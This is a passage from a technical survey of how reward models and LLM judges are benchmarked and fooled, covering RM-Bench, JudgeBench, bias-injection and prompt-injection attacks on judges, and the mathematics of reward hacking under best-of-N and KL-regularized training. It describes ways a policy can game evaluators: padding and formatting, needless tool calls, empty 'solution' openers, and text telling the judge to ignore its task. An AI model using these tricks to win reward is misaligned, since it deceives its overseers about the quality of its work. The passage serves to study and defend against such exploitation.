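One RM-Bench example pairs two explanations of Schrödinger's cat that differ only in whether the cat illustrates quantum superposition, which is right, or quantum entanglement, which is wrong. A reward model called URM-LLaMa-3-8B scored the right answer 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47, which gives the right answer about a 50% chance of being preferred under the Bradley-Terry formula. Adding a closing phrase about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong answer raised its score to 4.66, a far larger change than the error had made.

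Only the 129 chat items contain planted errors of this kind. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o answer factual questions. They then made it insert mistakes by using a many-shot jailbreak, a long prompt with many examples of a model doing what it would normally refuse to do. Human annotators confirmed that each original answer was accurate and that each altered one contained an error.

The wrong answers to the 529 maths and 228 coding items are ordinary mistakes. As in JudgeBench, GPT-4o answered each question several times, and Liu and colleagues kept one right and one wrong answer. The remaining 441 items concern safety. For 157 harmless prompts, the wrong answer is a refusal by GPT-4o, which was told to be overcautious. For 284 harmful prompts, the right answer is GPT-4o's refusal, and the wrong one comes from a version of Llama without safety training. These 284 pairs are the only ones whose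 two answers come from different models.

GPT-4o's answers are usually long and formatted in Markdown, with headings, bold type and lists. Liu and colleagues also had it make a plain-text version of each answer with the same content, and a short summary. Correct answers in the chat domain average 423 tokens with Markdown, 351 in plain text and 40 as summaries.

Each prompt therefore has three right and three wrong answers, which makes nine comparisons. *AdaJudge* (2026), a later paper on reward modelling, explains that three are easy because the right answer has the more elaborate style, three are normal because both answers have the same style, and three are hard because the wrong answer has the more elaborate style.

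Suppose a reward model gives an answer 1.0 point for being correct, 1.2 for being detailed and 0.5 for using Markdown. Each cell gives the result for the right answer, with the scores in brackets.

| Right answer | Against wrong, short (0.0) | Against wrong, detailed (1.2) | Against wrong, Markdown (1.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short (1.0) | Win (normal) | Loss (hard) | Loss (hard) |
| Detailed (2.2) | Win (easy) | Win (normal) | Win (hard) |
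| Markdown (2.7) | Win (easy) | Win (easy) | Win (normal) |

On this prompt, easy and normal accuracy are both 100%, hard accuracy is 33%, and the average is 78%. An ordinary test, which compares answers in the same style, would include only the diagonal, where the reward model makes no errors. A policy trained on these scores would gain 1.0 point by turning a wrong answer into a right one, and 1.7 points by turning a short answer into a detailed one with Markdown. It would probably learn the formatting first, because formatting earns more reward and is much easier to produce.

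The average score alone can't reveal this problem. A reward model that ignores correctness and always prefers the more elaborate answer would score 100% on easy comparisons, about 50% on normal ones and 0% on hard ones. One that always prefers the simpler answer would do the reverse, and both would average 50%. Four of the nearly 40 models that Liu and colleagues tested in 2024 illustrate the point.

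| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 69.5 |
| BTRM (Qwen2 7B) | 90.7 | 69.7 | 34.5 | 64.9 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 64.8 |

BTRM and SOLAR have almost the same average accuracy, but BTRM strongly favours elaborate answers while SOLAR slightly favours plain ones. A developer worried about a policy that pads its answers therefore has good reason to prefer SOLAR. The Skywork model had the highest average, yet its hard accuracy was 28% in maths and 31% in code. In more than two thirds of the hard comparisons in those domains, it preferred a wrong answer with more elaborate formatting to a plainer correct one.

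Nemotron scores correctness and verbosity separately, which should in principle prevent one from being mistaken for the other. Liu and colleagues plotted both scores for right and wrong answers. The correctness scores clearly separated the two groups in the safety domain, but they overlapped heavily in maths and code, so there they did little to identify the correct solution.

### Holding style constant or varying it

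JudgeBench holds style roughly constant, while RM-Bench varies it on purpose. A high JudgeBench score therefore indicates that a judge can find the error when the answers are otherwise similar, but not whether it still would if the wrong answer were longer and better formatted, as in RM-Bench's hard comparisons. JudgeBench's problems are harder, though, and it runs each comparison twice with the order of the answers swapped to catch judges whose verdicts depend on order. This check isn't needed when RM-Bench tests reward models.

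RM-Bench controls style imperfectly. In the chat domain, the detailed wrong answers are about 16% longer than the detailed right ones, so a preference for length lowers a reward model's score even in the normal comparisons. The short version of a wrong solution is a summary, which could leave out the faulty step. RM-Bench also varies only length and Markdown. A confident tone or an invented citation might sway a reward model just as much, but that weakness wouldn't affect the model's score.

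Reward models were less likely to catch unprompted errors than planted ones in RewardBench 2, and the RM-Bench results are similar. The Skywork model averaged 70% on RM-Bench's chat questions, where the errors are planted, but 61% on maths and 55% on code, where they are unprompted. This is weaker evidence than the RewardBench 2 comparison because maths and code may be harder to check than chat.

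### Agents and rubrics

Newer suites apply similar methods to AI agents, which carry out tasks by calling tools such as search engines and booking systems. An evaluator has to read the whole trajectory, meaning the sequence of messages, tool calls and tool outputs. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu et al., 2026) introduced Plan-RewardBench, which has 1,171 pairs of trajectories covering planning, recovery from errors, requests the available tools can't help with, and requests the agent should refuse.

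Its hard negatives come from three sources. Some are natural failures from running several models on the same task, for example when an agent picks the wrong tool or keeps to a plan after the user has changed the request. Wang and colleagues made others by applying fixed rules that damage a trajectory in a known way, such as dropping one of the user's constraints, changing a budget figure or repeating a failed tool call unchanged. The rest are made from the best trajectories, with a small edit to the agent's visible text that introduces one fault but leaves the recorded tool calls and outputs unchanged. An evaluator can catch some of these edits only by comparing the agent's claims with what the tools returned. Unaltered runs make up 70% of the suite's trajectories.

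Plan-RewardBench's labels are weaker than JudgeBench's, because most of its tasks have no single correct result. Three LLM judges graded each trajectory from 1 to 5, and Wang and colleagues paired higher-scoring trajectories with lower-scoring ones. Another judge then compared the two directly, and the suite includes only the pairs where that judge agreed with the label. This filter may have removed the trajectories that most mislead current judges, whereas LLMBar's filter kept the pairs that judges got wrong. Two people also reviewed 291 of the pairs and largely agreed with each other, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.71 to 0.86 depending on the type of task. These figures don't measure how often the two people agreed with the judges' labels.

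Alibaba's Qwen-Plus had the highest average accuracy in the April 2026 results, at 70.0%, compared with 50% for guessing. A reward model with 70 billion parameters scored 69.2%. GPT-5 got 85% on the refusal pairs but only 46% on the hardest multi-turn planning tasks. These subsets have just 51 and 73 pairs, so both figures are imprecise, but the gap between them is too large to be chance. Accuracy dropped sharply on inputs of more than 32,000 tokens, where several evaluators did worse than guessing.

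The kinds of error the judges made are more worrying than their average scores. Judges often preferred an agent that made needless tool calls to one that answered directly, and they gave credit for retrying a failed call without changing anything. A policy could easily learn to do either, since both only require making more tool calls.

Developers also use judges to grade agents against a rubric, a list of requirements that an output should meet. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tests how well judges do this with RuVerBench. Each of the benchmark's 2,458 items pairs one output with one requirement, and the judge decides whether the output meets it. The outputs are research reports, averaging 7,100 tokens, and records of coding agents at work, averaging 49,400 tokens.

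In one example, an agent has a hidden instruction never to reveal secret keys and never to mention this rule. When a user asks for a key, the agent correctly refuses but cites the rule as its reason. A judge was supposed to check that the agent didn't quote or paraphrase its hidden instructions, but it passed the output because the agent had kept the key secret. This is the same kind of mistake as preferring a good answer to a different question.

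RuVerBench reports balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of met requirements that the judge marks as met and the share of unmet requirements that it marks as unmet. A judge that marks every requirement as met therefore scores only 50%.

Two groups of people labelled every item independently and agreed on 90.4% of them, and Peng and colleagues settled the rest by rechecking the evidence. On average, people matched the final labels on 94.5% of research report items and 90.5% of coding items. The best LLM judges did about as well. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 94.7% on research reports, and GPT-5.4 scored 89.4% on coding. Smaller models did much worse on coding, where Qwen3.5-9B scored 72%.

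Balanced accuracy combines the two kinds of error, which is a drawback for training. A judge could score 89.4% by passing 98% of met requirements and 19% of unmet ones, or by passing 81% of met requirements and 2% of unmet ones. The first judge would reward nearly ten times as many failures as the second.

### Scores in September 2026

*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study of why judges disagree, reports the most recent results for the standard suites. It covers 21 open-weight models but no reward models that output only a score.

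The tables list two values for each judge and suite, joined by an arrow. The first is the accuracy of the judge's own verdicts. For the second, Cao and colleagues had the judge compare the two answers on 87 attributes, such as clarity and correctness. They then used 75% of the suite's labels to fit a weight for each attribute and measured how well the weighted comparisons predicted the other 25%.

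Only the first value describes the judge as a developer would use it, and the second can be badly misleading. Kimi-K3's entry for RM-Bench is 83.6 → 99.7, but Cao and colleagues used only one of the nine comparisons, in which the right answer is plain and the wrong one is elaborate and formatted. Picking the shorter answer every time would be correct on about 96% of these pairs, so the fitted weights could score highly just by rewarding plainness. On JudgeBench, where style doesn't indicate which answer is right, the same procedure lowered Kimi-K3's accuracy from 93.5% to 80.5%.

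The table gives the first value for eight of the judges and the mean for all 21.

| Judge | JudgeBench | RM-Bench (hardest pairing) | RewardBench 2 (pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 93.5 | 83.6 | 94.4 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 90.9 | 80.1 | 93.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 88.3 | 81.5 | 94.0 |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 81.2 | 83.6 | 93.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 81.2 | 64.7 | 89.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 71.4 | 62.6 | 89.4 |
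| Gemma-3-27B | 66.9 | 46.9 | 81.4 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 61.7 | 29.7 | 82.1 |
| Mean of 21 judges | 73.2 | 65.1 | 84.6 |

These figures aren't directly comparable with the official ones. Each judge saw a pair in only one order, so JudgeBench's penalty for contradictions, which was 9 points for the Skywork judge in 2024, doesn't apply. RewardBench 2 is also easier here, because each item has one wrong answer instead of three. If a judge's errors were independent, 94.4% on pairs would correspond to about 84% on the official format. Cao and colleagues also screened the pairs with Qwen3.5-27B, which may have removed some of the more confusing ones.

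RM-Bench's official hard accuracy averages three pairings, while the 83.6% score comes from only one. That pairing is probably the hardest, because its two answers differ most in style. The Skywork reward model that led in 2024 had a hard accuracy of 46.6%, so 83.6% is a large improvement, although it comes from an LLM judge.

Progress on JudgeBench is also too large for the change in rules to explain. Qwen3.5-4B, which has 4 billion parameters, scored 81%, while GPT-4o scored 57% with its better prompt in 2024. Model size matters less than one might expect, since DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.7 trillion parameters but scored ten points lower than Qwen3.5-4B. One possible reason is that only some judges worked through the problems at length before giving a verdict.

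### What the suites can still measure near the ceiling

Only a few items separate the top-ranked judges. On the 154 JudgeBench pairs that Cao and colleagues tested, Kimi-K3 got 144 right and Qwen3.6-27B got 140. On RewardBench 2, two pairs out of 414 separate Kimi-K3 from Gemma-4-31B. The margin of error for Kimi-K3 on JudgeBench is about 4 percentage points either way, so the order of these judges could easily change with another sample. Some of the remaining errors may also be mistakes in the labels. For example, RewardBench 2's factual labels come from two AI models that agreed with each other.

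Low scores on these suites can still rule out evaluators with serious weaknesses. Mistral-Small-24B's 82% on RewardBench 2 looks adequate, but it picked the right answer in only 30% of the RM-Bench pairs. Its run included an additional system prompt, which may have affected the result. Even so, a judge that picks the formatted wrong answer 70% of the time would be a poor source of rewards for a policy that controls its own formatting. RM-Bench's hardest pairing also separates judges that score almost the same on RewardBench 2.

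High scores are much weaker evidence, partly because the suites have few items. A verifier that accepts 2% of wrong answers has about a one in 20 chance of making no errors on a test with 154 wrong answers. In a training run like the one that produced 76,800 answers, the same verifier would reward 768 wrong answers if half of the total were wrong. A suite with a few hundred items can't measure error rates this low, but such rates may be high enough for a policy to find a pattern that the verifier accepts.

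A developer could restore the difficulty by applying JudgeBench's method to new questions. They would sample answers from a current model instead of GPT-4o and keep the questions that the model gets right only some of the time. The resulting pairs should be hard for judges of similar ability, as Claude's pairs were for Claude. However, the wrong answers would still be real attempts at the problem, and no one would have changed them in response to a judge's verdicts.

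## What happens when a bad answer is altered to fool the judge?

When a judge picks the wrong answer in JudgeBench, either it may be unable to solve the problem, or something irrelevant, such as a confident tone, may have swayed it. Altering the answers can help show which happened. A tester records the judge's verdict on a pair, changes the text in a way that shouldn't affect which answer is better, and records the verdict again. If a correct verdict becomes wrong, lack of knowledge is an unlikely explanation, because the problem hasn't changed.

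### Alterations that should not change the ranking

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applies 28 alterations to the items in RewardBench. Most change both answers in the same way, so the better answer should stay better. Some follow a template, such as adding extra quotation marks or a meaningless phrase at the end. Others imitate everyday noise, including typos, paraphrases, and machine translation into Spanish and back five times. The rest are specific to one subject. In code, for example, one alteration shortens the variable names, and a more adversarial one adds comments that label every line of the correct program bad and every line of the buggy program good.

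Wu and colleagues tested ten of the leading evaluators on RewardBench. Seven output a score, and three choose between two answers. All ten lost accuracy, and under some adversarial alterations they did worse than guessing.

The maths results help explain why RewardBench's maths items were so easy for some small reward models. Every right solution has its final answer in a LaTeX box, and every wrong one has it under a Markdown heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats without changing the mathematics, accuracy fell from over 95% to as little as 73%. A model that relied only on format would have dropped to about 5%, so even the worst-affected model must have used other information too, although its choice depended on the format for more than a fifth of the items.

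The alterations also changed the models' ranking. Of the seven models that output a score, the most accurate on the original items lost first place under 18 of the 28 alterations. This is a bigger problem for developers than the loss of accuracy, because they would still choose the same model if every model lost ten points.

Some of the alterations have little to do with misleading answers. One encodes the user's prompt with a letter-substitution cipher, and a reward model that can't decode it isn't necessarily easy to fool. When both answers change in the same way, the test measures how stable the scores are. An alteration benefits a policy only if it raises the score of a bad answer relative to the alternatives.

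### Alterations that favour the wrong answer

JudgeBiasBench, which Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, is closer to this situation. It covers 12 biases and starts from pairs of answers that people have ranked. For seven of the biases, including length, attractive formatting, confident tone and citations of authorities, Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrote both answers, adding the feature to the worse one and removing it from the better one. The tests for gender and race bias change only the better answer, adding an opening statement of the author's identity. The remaining three leave both answers unchanged but alter their order or the text around them, for example by claiming that most people prefer the worse one.

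A rewrite can accidentally change which answer is better. To guard against this, Zhou and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare the answers in the rewritten pairs and in the pairs with identity statements, and they kept only the pairs where Gemini's verdict still matched the human label. This left between 291 and 397 of the 500 pairs for each bias. The filter probably also removed some valid alterations that had misled Gemini, so the test may understate how easily a strong judge can be fooled.

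The main measure is the share of initially correct verdicts that become wrong after the alteration, which I will call the flip rate. If a judge gets 80 of 100 pairs right and the alteration makes 8 of those verdicts wrong, its flip rate is 8 out of 80, or 10%.

| Evaluator | Accuracy before alteration (%) | Flip rate, all biases (%) | Flip rate, length (%) | Flip rate, formatting (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
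| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 83.0 | 11.4 | 15.5 | 20.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 83.1 | 23.3 | 38.2 | 35.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 83.9 | 10.2 | 11.2 | 22.1 |
| Selene-1-Mini | 75.2 | 23.9 | 23.9 | 47.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 69.1 | 35.2 | 66.0 | 41.1 |
| Prometheus-7B-V2.0 | 66.1 | 42.4 | 51.2 | 53.2 |

The first two rows best show why this kind of test is useful. They cover two reward models with 8 billion parameters each and almost identical accuracy, so an ordinary benchmark would give a developer no reason to prefer either. But the second model's flip rate is twice the first's overall, and more than twice for length. A policy trained on the second model's scores would probably gain more by padding its answers.

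Flip rates can make a strong evaluator look worse than it is, because they count changes in only one direction. The alterations turned 288 of the Skywork model's correct verdicts into wrong ones, but they also turned 243 wrong verdicts into correct ones. Its accuracy fell only from 83.0% to 81.5%, a change that chance could plausibly explain. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 1,087 correct verdicts became wrong and 118 wrong ones became correct, and accuracy fell from 69% to 48%. So GPT-3.5 Turbo has a strong bias towards the altered answers, while many of the Skywork model's flips were probably in close calls that any rewording might have changed.

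55% of one reward model's correct verdicts became incorrect when the better answer opened with a statement of the author's race. This could reflect racial bias, but an irrelevant personal remark also arguably makes an AI system's answer slightly worse. Testing a neutral remark of the same length would help separate the two explanations.

### An automatic search for biases

Zhou and colleagues took their list of biases largely from earlier research. In *BIASSCOPE*, Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026) tried to find new biases automatically. Their search starts from seven known biases. A large model, Qwen2.5-72B, rewrites the wrong answers in RewardBench to appeal to one of these biases, and the judge under test compares them with the right answers. Whenever the judge chooses wrongly, it has to explain its choice and then elaborate on the explanation. The large model uses these explanations to name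 the bias behind each error, then merges duplicates.

Each candidate bias is then tested on JudgeBench. The large model rewrites every wrong answer to appeal to that bias, and if the judge's error rate goes up, the bias is added to the list. The cycle runs up to four times.

The search found between 14 and 48 biases in each of seven small judges. On average, the rewritten answers raised a judge's error rate on JudgeBench by 6.9 percentage points. The number of biases is high partly because any increase in errors is enough for one to count. In Qwen3-8B, a bias called moral licensing raised the error rate from 36.7% to 37.1%, a difference of two or three pairs out of 620. The judge's error rate on unaltered pairs varied by about as much from one round to the next. Several other biases listed for Qwen3-8B, such as elaboration, explanation, information and educational value, seem to be the same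 preference for detail under different names.

Length may also explain much of the effect. On RewardBench, the altered answers raised a Llama judge's error rate from 24.9% to 46.4%. When Lai and colleagues cut them back to the length of the originals, the rate was 27.9%. They conclude, fairly, that longer answers aren't the only cause of the increase, but about 86% of it disappeared with the extra text. The cut may also have removed whatever else was persuasive, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the effect was due to length alone.

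Lai and colleagues then used ten of the biases to build a harder version of JudgeBench, called JudgeBench-Pro. They made ten altered versions of each of 620 wrong answers and kept only the 1,341 pairs, out of 6,200, that Qwen3-32B judged wrongly whichever answer came first. Four people checked whether the altered answers were still wrong, with at least two checking each pair, and their agreement was very high (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.92). They removed 163 pairs in which both answers now had the same outcome, leaving 1,178. The altered answers in the final set are only 8.4% longer than the originals, so length is less of a concern here.

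| Judge | Error rate on JudgeBench (%) | Error rate on JudgeBench-Pro (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.7 | 74.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37.4 | 67.5 |
| Kimi-K2 | 27.4 | 56.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 23.4 | 47.5 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6 | 11.9 | 20.4 |
| Mean | 27.4 | 53.2 |

The mean error rate rose by 25.9 percentage points. One passage in the paper wrongly gives 25.9% as the error rate on JudgeBench-Pro, but the true rate is about twice that.

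It is unclear how much of this rise comes from the alterations. Qwen3-32B had to misjudge the altered pair, but it did not have to judge the original pair correctly, so a question that was already too hard for it could enter the set up to ten times, once with each alteration. The rise of 6.9 points among the small judges, measured without this filter, suggests that selecting hard questions matters a lot, although those were different judges. Testing the five judges on the original versions of the same 1,178 pairs would show how much the alterations contribute.

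Lai and colleagues found these ten biases in a judge with only 1.5 billion parameters. If much larger judges share them, testing a small, cheap judge can reveal weaknesses in an expensive one. All five judges are older than those that now score above 90% on JudgeBench, and it would be useful to know how the newer ones do.

### Empty answers and messages to the judge

An altered answer can fool a judge without attempting the problem. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao and colleagues (2025) gave LLM verifiers a question, its reference answer and a reply that contained no solution. Some replies were a single punctuation mark, and others were a stock phrase used to introduce a solution. The verifiers often accepted these replies as correct, which is worrying because they only had to compare each reply with the reference answer. A policy could also exploit this weakness easily, since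 such replies take almost no skill to produce.

Other alterations add text that addresses the judge. In *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 15 attack methods in a framework called RobustJudge and used it to test 13 models. Some methods insert an instruction to ignore the task, while others imitate the end of the judge's task or supply reasoning in favour of the bad answer. Seven of the 15 search for effective text by trial and error or by calculation, but under a limited budget these seven mostly did worse than the best fixed templates.

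The most effective method combines several templates. On translation, it succeeded in 95% of cases when four judges scored each altered answer on its own, and in 51% when they compared it with a good answer. The two figures measure very different things. The definition of success for single answers is extremely lenient. In a comparison, success means the judge fails to pick the good answer, which includes errors it would have made anyway.

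Li and colleagues calculate an attack's adjusted gain by subtracting the change in the answer's automatically measured quality from the change in its score (on a scale from 0 to 1). They count any positive result as a success, so an attack can succeed without raising the score. For example, if a bad translation scores 3 out of 10 both before and after the alteration, but the added text lowers its measured quality from 0.42 to 0.40, the adjusted gain is +0.02. This helps to explain how attacks on GPT-5 could have an average success rate of 83% but an average adjusted gain of only 0.12.

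The wording of a judge's prompt greatly affects how well it resists attacks. Li and colleagues tested three common prompts and one they had optimised for resistance, all on pairs of translations. The table shows how often each judge failed to pick the good translation, averaged over three attacks.

| Judge | Vanilla prompt (%) | Arena-Hard prompt (%) | Google Vertex prompt (%) | Optimised prompt (%) |
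|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenChat-3.5 | 11.0 | 2.1 | 3.1 | 6.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.0 | 15.4 | 9.8 | 3.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 40.3 | 61.7 | 44.3 | 17.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.0 | 1.1 | 42.8 | 0.6 |

Llama-3.1-8B's failure rate varies by more than 40 points depending on the prompt. For one attack, it ranges from 0% with the Arena-Hard prompt to 73% with Google's. None of the three common prompts is safest for every judge, since the Arena-Hard prompt is the best of them for Llama and the worst for Mistral. The optimised prompt does better on three of the four judges, but not on OpenChat, which Li and colleagues used to develop it. Resistance to attack therefore depends on both the judge and its prompt, so a published result may not hold for a developer who words the instructions differently.

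The success rate also depends on the task. In comparisons, attacks succeeded 70% of the time on text summaries, where developers most need judges, but only 28% to 31% of the time on logic, maths and factual knowledge.

### Can training or filtering fix these weaknesses?

Wu and colleagues tried to make reward models more stable by training them on paraphrases. For a prompt $x$, an answer $y$ with human score $s$, and a paraphrase $\tilde{y}$ of that answer, training minimises

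$$(r(x,y)-s)^2+\alpha\,(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde{y}))^2.$$

The first term penalises the reward model for missing the human score, and the second for scoring the answer and its paraphrase differently. The second term has a weight $\alpha$ of 10. Suppose the human score is 3, and the model scores the answer 3.2 and the paraphrase 2.7. The first term is 0.04 and the second is 2.5, so almost all of the penalty is for inconsistency. If the paraphrase were just another training example with a human score of 3, the total penalty would be only 0.13.

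On Chat Hard, the part of RewardBench with most of the misleading chat answers, the alterations lowered an ordinary reward model's score from 70.6% to 54.1% and the paraphrase-trained model's from 66.4% to 57.7%. The paraphrase-trained model was therefore 3.6 points better on the altered answers. Its score fell by 8.7 points, compared with 16.6 for the ordinary model, but more than half of that difference comes from its lower starting score. On safety items, it did worse than the ordinary model both before and after the alterations.

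More encouragingly, the training helped against alterations it did not include. On Chat Hard, the average drop in accuracy from alterations other than paraphrasing shrank from 17.1 to 8.9 points, while the drop from paraphrasing barely changed. When Wu and colleagues had each reward model choose the best of 64 answers, another LLM judge preferred the new model's choices in up to 59% of cases, even though the new model had lower accuracy on all four parts of the original RewardBench.

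Lai and colleagues trained judges on pairs of answers in which the wrong one had been altered. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model directly on preference pairs. Training on the ordinary pairs raised a Mistral judge's error rate on RewardBench from 14.3% to 20.6%, while training on the altered pairs lowered it to 13.3%. But the error rate in RewardBench's Chat Hard category barely changed, going from 35.7% to 35.5%, and a Llama judge got worse there. Training on altered pairs may have made the judges more accurate overall, but these results aren't good evidence that it made them harder to mislead.

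Zhao and colleagues dealt with empty answers more directly by training a verifier, Master-RM, on additional examples that contained only the opening of a solution and were labeled "incorrect". Master-RM rejected nearly all of the empty replies they tested. This training requires few resources and is worth doing, but it covers one type of failure, and a policy might still find another.

Filters that act before the judge reads an answer can block many attacks, but they also disrupt the judging of honest answers. In Li and colleagues' tests, attacks on translation succeeded about 60% of the time without a defence. Breaking the text into unusual fragments lowered this to 17% but preserved only 30% of the judge's normal scoring. A second language model that looked for attacks lowered it to 27% but let through only two thirds of the honest answers. Warnings in the judge's prompt had almost no effect.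 A developer could perhaps accept such losses when screening competition submissions, but in training, a filter that rejects a third of honest answers would itself distort what the policy learns.

### Failures that are on no one's list

These tests can include only alterations that a person thought of or a program derived from a list. Some evidence suggests that the lists are far from complete. Lai and colleagues found 12 biases in Mistral-7B when they ran one round of their search on a quarter of RM-Bench, and 27 when they used the whole benchmark. Some of these are surely duplicates or noise, but the number was still rising when they had used all the data. Researchers can extend the lists by writing new deceptive answers, as Huang and colleagues did, or by searching for failures with an optimizer.

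Misleading outputs can also arise without anyone planning them. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examines judges that decide whether a language model has produced harmful content. Researchers use these judges to measure how well attacks that alter the prompt break a model's safety training. A harmless output that the judge calls harmful therefore counts in the attack's favour, just as a wrong answer that a verifier accepts counts in a policy's favour.

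The study covers five ways of prompting four open models for harmful content, including plain requests with no attack. People labelled 6,642 outputs that the judge StrongREJECT had flagged as harmful, and found that only 1,437 (22%) were. On a balanced selection of these outputs, four other judges did little better than guessing. One of them, JailJudge, had an AUC between 0.48 and 0.64 on outputs from Llama-3.1-8B, depending on the attack, where 0.5 is chance.

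"Coin flip" is too harsh a description of safety judges in general. Human annotators labelled only outputs that StrongREJECT had already flagged, which left out the many obvious refusals that any judge would get right. The study therefore also doesn't show how many harmful outputs StrongREJECT missed. But this selection is quite informative about exploitation, because a policy in training is also rewarded for the outputs that a judge accepts.

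One of the attacks makes up to 10,000 small random changes to a prompt and keeps the output that a judge rates most harmful. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless output in a thousand, it would flag about ten out of 10,000. In one comparison, this attack had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest after a correction for false positives. Human labellers did not find the outputs consistently more harmful as the attacks went on. The process could therefore produce apparent successes without anyone designing a way to fool the judge.

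The hardest cases make up a separate set, JudgeStressTest, with 971 outputs that at most one of the four judges labelled correctly. To check that these are hard for judges in general, the researchers left out each judge in turn and selected outputs using the other three. On outputs that all three got wrong, three of the four left-out judges were between 17% and 30% accurate. The judges evidently share many of their errors, so a vote among several of them would not have solved the problem. A new judge that does well on JudgeStressTest has avoided mistakes that the four older judges share, but the outputs were not selected to target the new judge's own mistakes.

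## Why can a judge that is accurate on a fixed test fail under optimization?

A fixed test counts each of a judge's errors once. Best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning favour the answers the judge scores highest, so their results depend on which bad answers it overrates and by how much. Even a very rare error can determine the result if it gives a bad answer the highest score.

Suppose 0.1% of a policy's answers share some fault, and the judge scores these answers above all others but otherwise makes no mistakes. About 0.2% of random pairs contain exactly one faulty answer, so the judge's pairwise accuracy is about 99.8%, which would be outstanding on any ordinary benchmark. A random test of 1,000 answers contains one faulty answer on average, and has a 37% chance of containing none.

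### A rare error in best-of-N sampling

Best-of-N returns a faulty answer whenever the sample contains at least one, which happens with probability

$$1-(1-0.001)^N.$$

This probability is 1.6% for N = 16, 9.5% for N = 100, 63% for N = 1,000 and nearly 100% for N = 10,000. A larger sample is also more likely to contain an excellent answer, but this judge would choose the faulty one instead.

### A rare error in KL-regularized training

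Reinforcement learning with a KL term looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right],$$

where $r$ is the judge's score, $\pi_0$ is the starting policy and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. To find the best policy, define

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking the logarithm gives $r(y)=\beta\log(\pi^*(y)/\pi_0(y))+\beta\log Z$. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

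$$\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$, which multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales so the probabilities sum to 1.

If the judge scores every faulty answer 1 point above every other answer, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of a faulty answer by $e^{1/\beta}$.

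| β | Multiplier | Share of faulty answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.7 | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.7% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 13% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 96% |

Halving β from 0.2 to 0.1 squares the multiplier, so the share rises abruptly. The multiplier depends only on the ratio of the score gap to β, so a judge with a gap of 2 points would produce the same share at twice the β.

These shares describe the best possible policy under the objective, which a real training run may never reach. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove that wrong scores barely affect training over a limited time if the wrongly scored answers are improbable enough at the start. Their proof covers a simplified policy with a single prompt, exact gradients and no KL term, and the starting probability it allows shrinks exponentially with training time. They also point out that a wrong score generally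 does no harm if it is below the policy's average score at the start, because training makes such answers less likely. Accuracy on a fixed test counts both kinds of error as much as any other error.

A policy has to sample a faulty answer before training can reinforce it. At a rate of 0.1%, the 76,800-answer run that Lyu and colleagues describe would contain about 77 faulty answers, even if training never made them more common.

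### Low average error does not guarantee a good policy

A low average error also allows large errors on rare answers. Suppose a reward model's mean squared error, averaged over the starting policy's answers, is $\varepsilon^2$. An answer with probability $q$ contributes $q$ times its squared error to that average, so the error on that answer can be as large as $\varepsilon/\sqrt{q}$. In the example above, if the judge is off by 1 point on the faulty answers and exact on the rest, the mean squared error is 0.001, yet a policy that maximizes the score would produce only faulty answers.

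A low average error guarantees low regret if no answer is too rare. When every answer has a probability of at least $q$ and the root-mean-square error is $\varepsilon$, no single error can exceed $\varepsilon/\sqrt{q}$. The regret is then at most twice that, because in the worst case the reward model underrates the best answer by this amount and overrates a bad one by as much. If the rarest answer has a probability of one in a million, keeping the regret below 0.2 points requires a mean squared error below 0.00000001. But a 100-token answer whose tokens each have a probability of one half has a probability of about $10^{-30}$, and no feasible test could establish an error low enough to guarantee low regret when answers are that rare.

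Best-of-N limits the search to N answers, and Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, work out how much protection this gives. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, their upper bound on the regret is

$$\frac{C}{N}+\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}.$$

The first term falls as N grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good answer. $C$ measures how rarely the starting policy produces the kind of answers it is compared with. The second term is the regret caused by the reward model's errors, and it rises with N. They also prove that such regret can occur even when good answers are not especially rare. For any $\varepsilon$ up to 0.25 and practically any N, some combination of policy, reward model and true reward gives a regret of at least about $\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$.

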